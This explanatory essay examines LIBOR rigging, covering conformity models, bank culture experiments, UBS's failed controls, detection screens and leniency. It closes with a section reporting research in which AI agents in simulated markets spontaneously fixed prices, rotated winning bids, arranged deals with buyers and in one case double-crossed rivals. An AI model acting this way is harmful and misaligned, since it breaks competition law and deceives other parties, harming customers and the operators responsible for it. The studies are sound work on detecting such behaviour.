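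If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r, which happens in the first crowd only when everyone has joined and in the second immediately after the first person acts.

Granovetter found the same result with less evenly spaced thresholds. He considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people joined if the standard deviation, a measure of the thresholds' spread, was just under 12.2, but nearly all of them joined if it was just over 12.2.

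A panel of banks could behave in the same way. Suppose one bank is so worried about its reputation that it will lowball alone, a second will lowball once one other bank has, a third once two have, and so on up to the sixteenth. All sixteen then lowball, even though fifteen would have stayed honest if all the others had. If the second bank had been slightly less worried, the panel might have stayed almost entirely honest. So widespread lowballing is poor evidence that most of the banks were willing to start it.

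The same reasoning explains why honesty was hard to restore. In June 2008 UBS was in effect the first bank to try, and it gave up within about two weeks because it saw no other bank follow. Some other banks may have been willing to try if two or three had done so before them.

Friendship can change the result. In an example from Granovetter, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined in, and another person will join once half have. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. Counting each friend twice raises the share from 48 to 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. In the Bloomberg article that InvestmentNews republished, the accounting professor Michael Kraten said that bankers on the panels saw one another as competitors "but also as friends". However, managers and treasury departments made the decision to lowball, and they may have cared more about the press than about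 friends at other banks.

The model omits several things that mattered in 2008. People in the square can see who is rioting, but a bank could see only its rivals' submissions, not their real borrowing costs, so it could only guess who was lowballing. Rioting is also a yes-or-no choice in the model, but a bank could lower its submission by two basis points or by twenty. Finally, Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, which makes the model less useful for a period when a newspaper article, a bank failure or a call from a central bank could change every bank's threshold on the same day.

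### Did banking culture make people dishonest?

Conformity could also work through a general culture that makes bankers more willing to lie at work than outside it. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked half the employees about their jobs and the other half about their leisure. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which results would earn money. Reporting ten wins could earn them 200 dollars.

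Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6 per cent of the time, and those reminded of their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*. If the bankers reminded of their jobs actually won half their tosses, they misreported about one loss in six.

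The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference could not arise because dishonest people choose banking. They also ran a similar test on 133 people in other industries. Those who had thought about their jobs reported about 3 percentage points fewer wins than the others. Collins pointed out in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* that this difference could easily have been chance.

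A larger study did not find the effect. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) ran the experiment with 1,282 people, including 768 bankers, in the Asia Pacific region, the Middle East and Europe. Reminding the bankers of their work made no significant difference to how many wins they reported.

That doesn't settle the matter, because banks could refuse to take part. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed. Maréchal told Inverse that willing banks were hard to find. After the publicity around the first study, the banks most confident in their culture may have been the most likely to agree.

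In a summary from the University of Zurich, the original researchers said their results did not show that the whole industry had a dishonest culture, but strengthened the hypothesis that culture had contributed to scandals such as LIBOR. The failed replication weakened that hypothesis. Even if the original result held, it would be only indirect evidence of a norm, since a question about work might just make people think about money.

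Researchers still disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Professional Identity, Competition, and Unethical Behavior*, Jiang and Wang (2026) registered an experiment in Chinese banks. They expect that reminding people of their professional identity will make them more honest and that competition will make them less honest.

### What managers tolerated

Traders at UBS often didn't hide rate requests from colleagues, which suggests that managers didn't disapprove of the requests. In June 2009 a submitter invited requests about EURIBOR in a chat with 58 participants. A manager later warned him privately to be careful, and he agreed that they shouldn't have discussed it in a public chat. The manager seems to have been concerned that people could see the invitation, rather than that the submitter had made it.

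The Financial Services Authority found that 11 UBS managers took part in improper requests, and that at least two other managers and five senior managers knew about the practice. The August 2007 email with the instruction to "err on the low side" described profits from the fix as a secondary priority "for now". The regulator inferred that every recipient must have known that such profits normally came first.

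The two kinds of misconduct sometimes conflicted. In October 2008 a manager complained that UBS's instruction to stay in the middle of the panel had raised the yen fix by half a basis point. His positions would lose $4 million for each basis point the rate rose. The next day he asked for an exception for yen, and later that day he reported that UBS had agreed to submit a slightly lower rate.

Public criticism did little to stop requests. On the day *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the banks' honesty, a UBS manager and a submitter discussed the article. About two hours later, the submitter asked the manager whether he wanted anything from sterling LIBOR. The manager asked for it to be higher, and they agreed on a figure.

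UBS also made misconduct easy to miss. It had no policy on LIBOR submissions until August 2008 and gave submitters no formal training, and five internal audits found nothing. In September 2009 it stopped traders from choosing submissions, but their incentives remained, and they kept making requests, disguised as "market colour", or general news about the market. This suggests that tolerance helps explain why the practice lasted so long.

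### What the authorities knew

Central banks had warnings about lowballing years before anyone was punished. The New York Fed analyst who took the Barclays call in April 2008 was sympathetic. In June 2008 Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, sent the Bank of England recommendations for reform, including one to remove the incentive to misreport. The British Bankers' Association consulted on changes that month, but banks continued to estimate their own borrowing costs and publish the results.

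People still dispute what the Bank of England wanted. On 29 October 2008 Paul Tucker, one of its senior officials, telephoned Bob Diamond, who ran Barclays' investment bank. According to Diamond's note, Tucker said that senior people in government were asking about Barclays' high submissions, and that the submissions did not always need to be as high as they had been.

Diamond passed this on to a deputy, Jerry del Missier, who took it as an instruction and had the submissions lowered. In 2012 Tucker told MPs that the end of the note gave the wrong impression. He said he had been worried that Barclays' daily borrowing made the bank look desperate for money. Diamond told the MPs he had not understood the call as an instruction. The Financial Services Authority concluded that the Bank of England had given no instruction, and that the message had been misunderstood as it passed down through Barclays.

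In 2017 the BBC broadcast a recording of a call between a Barclays manager and Peter Johnson, a submitter who had since pleaded guilty to acting on traders' requests. The manager said the bank was under "very serious pressure" from the government and the Bank of England to lower its submissions. Johnson objected that this would break the rules. The recording is good evidence that Barclays staff believed the authorities wanted lower rates, but weaker evidence of what Tucker said, because the manager was repeating a message from others.

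Official pressure cannot have started lowballing, because UBS gave its first instruction more than a year before Tucker's call. But a submitter who heard that the Bank of England wanted lower rates had less reason to think lowballing was wrong. The same would be true of a Barclays employee who confessed to a central bank and saw nothing happen.

### How a favour becomes routine

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described how corruption can outlast the people who begin it. An organisation builds a corrupt act into its routines, members find reasons to think the act acceptable, and newcomers learn both the act and the reasons from their colleagues. Each process makes the others easier. For example, a routine needs little thought, so people have fewer occasions to question it.

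UBS's Swiss franc rounding was such a routine, because it favoured the bank every day without anyone having to ask. The "standing order" for high yen submissions worked similarly. The justifications Ashforth and Anand listed include loyalty to the group and the belief that others do the same or worse. A UBS manager used both in a December 2007 email, writing that "everyone will be trying to influence the fixing next Monday" and that UBS should do what was best for the bank.

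That email is also some of the best evidence that traders were conforming. The manager believed his rivals would try to move the rate and gave this as a reason for UBS to do so. But he had so much at stake that he might have made the request whatever he expected his rivals to do.

Ashforth and Anand write that newcomers often begin with small acts that are easy to excuse and move on to larger ones. A submitter who has agreed to raise a figure by half a basis point for a colleague may find it harder to refuse a full point the next week. The junior colleague who helped with "operation 6m" while Trader A was away asked him whether he wanted small drops from that day and a big one the following Tuesday. By then the junior was discussing how to carry out the plan, and a manager had already approved the small drops.

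This account explains why other banks did the same things less well than it explains how misconduct could survive at UBS after Trader A left. Ashforth and Anand were writing mainly about what happens inside an organisation. The most likely reason traders at different banks made similar requests is that every panel bank gave its traders the same opportunity, and some yen traders then helped one another. Banks that lowballed had a different reason to behave alike, because each could see its rivals' submissions every morning.

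## How was the rigging found, and which methods worked?

Journalists and economists could see the banks' LIBOR submissions too, and from 2008 they searched them for signs of false reporting. They found good reasons to suspect lowballing, but they could not see the requests traders sent to submitters. Those requests came out after regulators asked banks for information and some banks reported themselves in return for immunity.

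### Warnings from the market and the press

One of the earliest complaints came in the early 1990s from Douglas Keenan, a trader who had lost money. According to his account on Informath, the London futures exchange Liffe settled his contract at a rate a few basis points away from the rates on his screens. Liffe replied that it had used the British Bankers' Association's poll, as the contract required. More experienced colleagues told Keenan that banks misreported their rates in ways that generally made them money.

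Early press attention to submissions probably made lowballing worse. On 3 September 2007, Barclays' dollar submissions for three loan lengths were six to nine basis points above the next highest, and a Bloomberg columnist asked what the market knew about the bank. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) recounts the CFTC's findings on how Barclays responded. Senior managers told submitters to avoid attracting attention. On 29 November, the submitters believed 5.50 per cent was the right figure for one loan length, but it would have put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks, so they submitted 5.30 per cent to match another bank.

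*The Wall Street Journal* questioned the banks' honesty in April 2008. In a second article on 29 May, it compared their submissions with the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure. When insurance on a bank becomes expensive, lenders should charge that bank more, but several banks submitted much lower rates than the insurance prices implied. The newspaper conceded that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying" (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012), in *Libor manipulation?*). Also in May, two employees of the New York Fed reported that people in the market doubted whether banks could borrow at the rates they submitted (Cheun and Raskin (2008), in *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility*).

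The British regulator, the FSA (predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority), had many such warnings. After the Barclays fine, its internal auditors used software to search 17 million of its documents and emails for "IBOR", and read the 97,000 that matched (FSA, 2013). They found 74 sets of communications that referred, or might have referred, to lowballing, including 26 that did so directly. Most of those 26 dated from April to June 2008, and the clearest were two telephone calls from Barclays.

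The auditors concluded that the regulator should have considered lowballing instead of blaming only the crisis and the way LIBOR worked. Its staff were worried about whether banks would survive, and submitting rates for LIBOR was not a regulated activity. The staff had enough information about lowballing but did not connect it.

None of the 97,000 documents mentioned traders' requests. The *Journal*'s April article had quoted a warning that banks might submit false rates to profit from derivatives, but the regulator's files held no evidence that any bank did.

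By May 2009 the CFTC had sent information requests to certain firms, and the British regulator was working with it. Youle credits the published evidence with prompting these enquiries. The European Commission's investigations into yen and euro derivatives began in late 2011, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *European Commission issues record fines* (2013).

### Submissions that barely moved

A screen is a statistical test that searches prices or submissions for patterns typical of collusion. One screen, the variance test, looks for prices that cluster too tightly across firms or stay the same while costs change, because a cartel tends to change its price rarely, since each change needs another agreement.

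In an invented example, four banks can borrow at 2.00, 2.04, 2.09 and 2.15 per cent on Monday, and by Friday each must pay ten basis points more. If they submit their true borrowing costs, the standard deviation across the banks, a measure of spread, is about 5.6 basis points on both days, and the average rises by ten. If all four submit 2.05 on both days, the spread and the rise are zero, and the test flags them. In practice, outsiders don't know the banks' borrowing costs, so they have to compare submissions with other interest rates.

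In August 2008, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper, which used LIBOR submissions from January 2007 to May 2008. This and later research found two anomalies: LIBOR was essentially constant for nearly a year, and the sixteen banks submitted almost identical figures (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012, *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*).

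But the paper did not confirm the newspaper's suspicion that banks understated their costs. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, describe its evidence as inconclusive.

The calm also has an innocent explanation. The US Federal Reserve held its target interest rate at 5.25 per cent from June 2006 to September 2007, so banks' short-term costs had little reason to move. In the first seven months of 2007, the highest and lowest dollar submissions were only one or two basis points apart. In *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil*, Gyntelberg and Wooldridge (2008) regarded this tight clustering as normal for a quiet market. Both were economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

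Banks also often repeated their submissions from one day to the next. Youle found that over 40 per cent of three-month dollar submissions between 2005 and early 2011 were the same as the bank's submission the day before. In the last 15 months of that period the share was 62 per cent, even though related rates changed significantly from day to day. Collusion could cause this, but so could a submitter who had no recent loans to go by and left the previous day's figure in place.

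Another study that Youle describes found that the digits in submissions did not follow Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many real data sets. The mismatch may only mean that submitters chose figures by judgement, as the LIBOR question required.

The variance test was also poorly suited to the misconduct that regulators later found. It works best when a whole panel has agreed to hold a rate steady. A trader who persuades one submitter to add two basis points for a day makes the submissions more varied. Trader A's 2009 plan to have three banks lower their submissions in turn would also have made the submissions look less coordinated.

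### Submissions in suspicious places

The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle designed a test for traders' requests before any bank had admitted to them. The abstract of their 2010 paper, reproduced in *LIBOR Economics* (2012), reports that banks' submissions were hard to explain by observable measures of their costs, including the same bank's submissions in other currencies. It also reports that submissions bunched around particular points, as one would expect if banks wanted to move the rate.

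The bunching results from how LIBOR was calculated. In the earlier example of sixteen banks, the bank at 0.61 could lower the fix just as much by submitting 0.53 as by submitting 0.10. If a bigger lie is more likely to attract attention, the best choice is 0.53, the fourth-lowest figure among the other fifteen banks. Banks that want a low fix should therefore cluster at the fourth-lowest figure, and banks that want a high one at the fourth-highest.

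Youle's thesis contains a later version of the paper, which expresses this as:

q = c + (v / 8δ) × G(q)

Here q is the bank's submission and c is its true borrowing cost. v is the bank's profit from a rise in the fix, which is negative if it wants a lower rate, and δ measures how quickly the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. G(q) is the chance that the submission will be among the eight that count, and the 8 appears because each of those makes up an eighth of the average. Once a submission is too low to count, G is zero and the bank gains nothing by lowering it further.

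A bank that understates its figure to look sound cares how that figure compares with its rivals', so it has no particular reason to stop at the fourth-lowest. The test can therefore separate the two motives, which a comparison with other interest rates cannot do.

Some bunching would happen by chance or because similar banks have similar costs. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each bank's submission from all the banks' recent submissions and checked whether the real figures bunched more than the predicted ones. They used three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to early 2011. The real figures bunched significantly more in every period, except that one version of the test did not show this for October 2009 to January 2011.

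Youle argues that such strong results contradict the view that a few traders occasionally broke the rules. The screens are probably most useful as evidence of how often rigging happened, because messages show who asked for what but don't reliably show frequency. But the argument depends on the model of honest costs being roughly right.

The test also does not reliably identify the culprit. If an honest bank has the fourth-lowest figure, banks that want a lower rate will move towards it, and the honest bank will look as suspicious as they do. The test is also weak when rigging is rare. In simulations where rigging lowered LIBOR by an average of 0.83 basis points, the test detected a manipulating bank at least 97 per cent of the time. When the average effect was 0.22 basis points, the detection rate was only 50 to 60 per cent in samples of 150 or 250 days.

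### Why two official reviews found no manipulation

The BIS article of March 2008 found little evidence of manipulation. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge compared LIBOR with similar rates before and after 9 August 2007, when the crisis began. A dollar rate published in New York had averaged one basis point below LIBOR before that date and rose to almost seven above it afterwards. Lowballing could have produced this change, but many of the same banks submitted figures for euro LIBOR, which stayed level with EURIBOR. This is weak evidence against lowballing, because both euro rates relied on banks' estimates, and the gap would not have changed if banks had lowballed on both.

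The article also looked at futures, which banks use to bet on interest rates. In the third quarter of 2007, banks and other commercial traders had sold unusually many dollar interest rate futures. The economists wrote that these sellers would have gained from a lower LIBOR, but LIBOR rose. This argument appears to be backwards, because the price of those futures is 100 minus the interest rate, so a seller gains when the rate rises. Even so, the rise isn't evidence of manipulation, since the crisis would have raised LIBOR anyway.

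As a last check, the economists drew 5,000 random samples from each day's submissions and averaged them. The results did not differ significantly from the published rate. So trimming had dealt well with extreme figures, but resampling the submissions can't show whether they were honest. They acknowledged that trimming alone would not help if most banks behaved strategically.

According to the FSA's auditors, an October 2008 report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) acknowledged that LIBOR had diverged from other measures of borrowing costs but did not conclude that banks were lowballing. After the scandal broke, the IMF (2012) still described LIBOR as reasonably accurate most of the time, with the "glaring exception" of the period just after Lehman Brothers failed. Youle cites a study by Kuo and co-authors that similarly found LIBOR submissions were 10 to 30 basis points below comparable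 rates after Bear Stearns and Lehman failed, and indistinguishable from them at other times.

These findings are compatible with what regulators later discovered. Comparing LIBOR with other interest rates can reveal an error of 20 basis points, but not an error of a quarter of a basis point, which could be worth half a million dollars to Trader A.

### Why a flag is not proof

Even a good screen will mostly flag clean markets if rigging is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 2 per cent are rigged. If the screen catches 80 per cent of the rigged markets but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones, it will flag 16 rigged markets and 49 clean ones.

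| | Rigged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, are right. The screen's error rate on clean markets is low, but clean markets outnumber rigged ones 49 to 1.

Flags are more reliable when the authority already has some reason for suspicion. If, perhaps because of customer complaints, it screens only a group of markets of which 20 per cent are rigged, four out of five flags will be right. Adding a second screen with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags in the original example from a quarter to about 84 per cent, if the two screens make unrelated mistakes. But two tests that look for steady rates would both have flagged an innocent panel in early 2007, when the Federal Reserve wasn't moving its target.

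A correct flag doesn't identify the offence. Abrantes-Metz and Metz note that nearly identical submissions could result from explicit collusion, tacit collusion or no cooperation at all. They have always argued that statistics alone can't be the final proof of illegal behaviour, though they think screens can sometimes help show which kind of collusion is more likely. But screens are cheap to run, and a flag may be enough to justify asking a firm for its messages.

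### The race to confess

Leniency gives cartel members a reason to report each other. The European Commission grants full immunity from fines to the first member that reveals a secret cartel, and can reduce the fines of other members that cooperate. In answers reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Antitrust* (2013), the Commission called leniency its "main and most effective tool" for detecting cartels.

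The offer works because each member has to worry that another will report first. Suppose a bank expects to earn another 20 million euros from a cartel, and will be fined 100 million if the authorities discover it. If the bank reports the cartel, it earns nothing more but pays no fine. Staying silent is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery, including the risk that another member reports first, is below 20 per cent. So a newspaper article or an official enquiry can break up a cartel without proving anything, by making every member more nervous about the others.

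UBS benefited most from immunity. In the yen case it avoided a fine of 2.5 billion euros, according to Mondaq, while Citigroup avoided 55 million euros for one of the infringements. UBS's saving exceeded the total of 1.71 billion euros that the Commission imposed on the eight banks it fined in December 2013. Barclays received immunity for revealing the EURIBOR cartel (Safane, *EC Fines Banks €1.71 Billion in Interest Rate Derivatives Cases*). UBS avoided about 285 million euros in the two currency cases of 2019, according to Markets Media, and also received immunity in the third currency case, Sterling Lads. Deutsche Bank received immunity in the British government bond case.

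UBS was already under pressure when it went to the Commission about yen LIBOR. In June 2008 it had expected regulators or customers to take action over its LIBOR submissions, and a year later it received a regulator's enquiry. Leniency therefore did not start the LIBOR investigations, but it seems to have revealed to the Commission the collusion between rival banks, which neither journalists nor screens had found. Leniency was more important at the start of the currency cases, because UBS revealed those cartels.

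Leniency also gives banks a reason to search their own records. In the Three Way Banana Split case, each bank's fine reduction depended on how soon it cooperated and how much its evidence helped, so a bank that wanted a large reduction had to find useful messages before its rivals did.

Leniency cannot reveal everything. A submitter who copied Lord Libor's email without knowing that it was skewed had nothing to confess. A bank that rigged its own submissions without help was not in a cartel, so it had no partner that might confess first. Immunity also covers only the Commission's fines. An immune bank's customers can still sue it for damages, and other authorities can still punish it. UBS, for example, paid the British regulator 160 million pounds over LIBOR and EURIBOR.

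### Reading the messages

Most of the proof came from chats, emails and recorded calls. These can show that someone asked for a figure and why, while submissions can show only that it was surprising. The regulator could also check the messages against the submissions, as it did with about 100 written requests at Barclays.

Messages could also help clear a firm, because they gave judges details to test that a statistical screen does not provide. In the ICAP case, the Commission had left out the opening words of an email, and the General Court annulled one of the findings against the firm after reading them.

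Investigators still have to find the right messages. The search for "IBOR" at the FSA reduced 17 million documents to 97,000. On a trading floor, the same search would have missed many of the most incriminating messages, because traders rarely wrote the full name of the rate. Trader A asked Farr to keep "6s" unchanged, and he and his ICAP broker called their manipulation "arbi". A search also can't find requests that colleagues made in person.

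The banks' records were revealing partly because traders did not expect outsiders to read them. Dealers left months of conversation in persistent chatrooms, and UBS staff discussed requests in chats with dozens of colleagues. Message review may work less well on people who know they are being monitored.

### Why UBS's own controls found nothing

UBS's compliance staff found none of the misconduct, although they were better placed to find it than any outsider because the bank had the positions, messages and submissions. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, UBS's internal auditors examined the relevant business five times between 2005 and 2010 without noticing the manipulation, and the bank's monitoring systems did not detect any wash trades.

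The first proper review began in 2008, after the articles in *The Wall Street Journal*. It covered only dollar LIBOR, because that was the rate in the news. UBS wanted to show that its submissions had not followed its trading positions, so it asked a submitter to compare the two for December 2007 to March 2008. He had chosen the dollar submissions in those months himself. He had also turned down a trader's request in that period, but did not report receiving it.

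The comparison would probably have missed the misconduct anyway, because it used the bank's net position. If one trader gains 2 million dollars when the rate rises by a basis point and another loses 2 million, the bank's net position is zero. The submissions will then appear unrelated to that position, even if the submitter helps the first trader every day.

In August 2008 the review led to UBS's first formal procedures. Managers had to compare submissions with the bank's average funding costs or the published rate, and explain any difference of more than ten basis points. Traders usually asked for much smaller changes. A submission nine basis points too high would not set off an alert, but it could raise the fix by a little over one basis point. The procedures also required reports for yen, the currency with by far the most requests at UBS, but the bank never produced them. The reports it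 did produce did not identify any manipulation.

UBS put four managers in charge of the process, all of whom already knew about the manipulation. It also forgot to circulate the new procedures to anyone who had not helped write them. Traders would have learned little from them anyway, because the procedures did not state that trying to influence LIBOR was wrong.

The internal auditors relied on this system. In early 2009 they read the procedures and some of the reports, and recommended no changes. Their final report did not mention LIBOR submissions, and the other four audits did not consider them.

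The wash trades should have been easier to catch. A system that checks for dangerous losses could easily miss two trades that cancel each other out, but a simple search for matching opposite trades would probably have found them.

UBS took responsibility for submissions away from its traders in September 2009, but the regulator found at least 15 plainly improper communications after that, directly involving at least ten people. In June 2010 a former submitter said he was going to set the six-month rate one basis point higher. A manager replied that he thought the former submitter no longer set it, and the former submitter explained that he gave the new team his "opinion". The new procedures had told that team to consider traders' views of the market.

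Some managers who had joined in or looked away were also responsible for the checks, so better statistics would have fixed only part of the problem. Outside regulators were slow and knew less, but they did not have to report their findings to people who had taken part.

### Did enforcement stop the rigging?

Gandhi and colleagues tested this with LIBOR submissions from 2001 to 2012 for twelve combinations of currency and loan length. They did not know the banks' positions, so they estimated them from share prices. If a bank's shares tend to rise when LIBOR rises, the bank probably holds contracts that gain from a higher rate. They then checked whether banks with more to gain from a high rate submitted higher figures over the following month.

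Before 2011, when a bank's estimated exposure rose by one standard deviation, its average submission rose by 0.07 basis points over the next month. This effect is tiny, but the average includes days when nobody wanted to move the rate. The pattern was stronger at the five banks that regulators later punished most severely. After 2010 it disappeared at every bank, including those that regulators never punished.

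The way LIBOR worked did not change until 2013, so new rules can't explain why banks stopped. The researchers concluded that banks stopped because they feared penalties and damage to their reputations. The researchers found evidence of lowballing only when banks were in distress.

This is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that enforcement caused the change. The researchers had no similar, uninvestigated panel for comparison, and share prices are a noisy measure of a bank's positions. Showing that a small effect has disappeared from two years of data is also harder than detecting it in ten.

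Fear of punishment may have stopped the rigging of LIBOR, but it did not make the banks cautious in every market. By the Commission's dates, the Sterling Lads currency cartel, which included UBS, Barclays and RBS, began after the LIBOR investigations had become public. Currency dealers may not have realised that they could be punished too.

It is also unclear whether rigging paid. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that it added 15.39 billion dollars to the market value of the five most heavily penalised banks between 2001 and 2010. Those banks' own attempts accounted for 4.15 billion of this, and the rest came from other banks moving the rate in their favour. Penalties for all nine banks that settled came to nearly 9 billion dollars, which is more than the five banks gained from their own attempts but much less than their total gain.

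### From estimates to transactions

The first reforms kept LIBOR but changed how banks submitted their rates. The Intercontinental Exchange took over from the British Bankers' Association, and LIBOR no longer covered the less important currencies and loan lengths. Each bank had to name a person responsible for its submissions and keep records for auditors. Individual submissions stayed secret for three months.

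The delay reduced the motive for lowballing, because a bank with high costs no longer had to reveal them in the middle of a crisis. But it also prevented journalists and economists from examining submissions until months later. Youle warned that anonymous submissions could encourage manipulation by traders, because it would be harder to detect.

Benchmarks based on actual transactions avoid this trade-off. The Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which replaced dollar LIBOR, is the median interest rate on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. These loans total more than a trillion dollars a day. To move the rate, a trader would have to change the terms of real loans on a scale few banks could afford. And because the loans are secured, the rate is weak evidence of any bank's health, so banks have no reason to lowball it.

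The currency fix was based on real trades in a one-minute window, and it was still rigged. A transaction-based benchmark is safest when it covers heavy trading over a long period, and a screen for rigging has to examine orders and trades instead of submissions.

Authorities now expect firms to do much of the monitoring. British and EU rules require trading firms to record relevant calls and electronic messages, look for suspicious orders and report them. Staff can avoid this by using private messaging apps, and in 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how large banks were handling this. Competition authorities also screen data for signs of collusion outside finance. In early 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority was piloting an AI tool to scan bids for public contracts. Most of the contracts scanned will be honest, so investigators still need other evidence before accusing anyone.

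## Do AI agents collude when they can talk to one another?

AI agents have repeatedly agreed to fix prices in simulated markets when they could send one another messages, even though nobody told them to collude. Some of these agreements soon collapsed. In one 2026 simulation, an agent persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then charged a cent less. In other experiments, agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, so it is harder to say how much difference talking makes.

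### The Bertrand pricing game

Economists often study price fixing with a game called Bertrand competition. Several sellers offer the same product and choose their prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three firms sell identical drinks that cost them 1 dollar each, and 120 customers will each pay up to 2 dollars for one. If all three firms charge 2 dollars, each makes a profit of 40 dollars. But if one firm charges 1.99, it wins every customer and makes almost 120 dollars. Its rivals then have a reason to charge 1.98, and so on until the price is close to 1 dollar and no firm makes much profit.

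If the firms meet again every round, a threat can keep the price up. Suppose each firm charges 2 dollars until someone undercuts, and 1 dollar for ever afterwards. A firm that undercuts earns about 120 dollars once and then nothing. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns 40 dollars in every round. Which is better depends on the firm's patience, δ, which is the value it puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. The repeated profits are worth:

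40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

This equals 120 dollars when δ is two thirds, so a less patient firm will undercut. With n firms, each earns 1/n of the total profit, and the agreement can last only if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Each seller's share of 120 dollars | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.875 |

A low δ can also mean that the game will probably end soon. If the sellers know which round is the last, the threat fails altogether, because nobody can punish a price cut made in the last round. Every seller should therefore undercut in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

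Many experiments use a milder version in which the products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts wins only some of its rivals' customers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition for two such sellers:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

D is a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, C is its profit from colluding, and N is its profit from competing. The same reasoning works for more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-seller market in which a seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price, 0.34 if it cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. The seller needs a patience of about 0.54 to resist that cut, whereas each of four sellers of identical drinks would need 0.75.

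Rivals also have to notice a price cut before they can punish it. In Keppo and colleagues' model, if two sellers of identical drinks each notice only half of the other's cuts, the patience they need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

These formulas show when an agreement could last, but not how sellers would settle on a price. Messages could help them do that, but messages aren't binding, so an agent can promise to charge $2 and then charge $1.99.

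### Agreements within a few rounds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game in which they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with a private channel started to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed minimum prices by round 3. In round 1, before any price war could have taught it to do so, an agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

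Anthropic did not report how many times it ran the game, which models it used or how high the minimum prices were. The result is good evidence that agents can reach an agreement quickly, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how long they keep to it. Talking also doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma from the same post, agents could communicate, but they all defected at once and earned less.

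*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested more models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had already documented sellers coordinating in simulated auctions of this kind. The *Inquiry* auction ran for eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted a price without seeing the others' current prices. A matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their prices, so a seller asking 40 and a buyer bidding 64 would trade at 52.

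The agents had a chat system similar to WhatsApp. Their instructions did not suggest what to use it for and allowed them to stay silent. Sellers used it to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning. One GPT-4o agent proposed that it win the current round by asking 70 while its rival asked 71, and that the rival win the next.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, both from the same developer. Eight of the 13 models reached that score in fewer than half of their games.

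These scores probably overstate how often the sellers formed cartels. When the experimenters stopped sellers from talking to one another, some sellers arranged prices with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with a buyer to ask 40 and receive a bid of 64, and that game received a score of 9. Such a deal may subvert a sealed auction, but it isn't a cartel, because the buyer and seller are not competitors. The model that assigned the scores was also one of the 13 tested. The experiment did not compare prices with and without chat, so it shows what the agents tried to do but not how much they raised prices.

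### Vending machine cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by Andon Labs, AI agents manage competing vending machines and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 ever proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

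Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, so sending more emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

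Opus 4.8 took part in four cartels, even though the earlier post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Andon Labs had found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it saw in other recent Claude models. A model that doesn't lie to suppliers in tests can apparently still agree to fix prices with a competitor.

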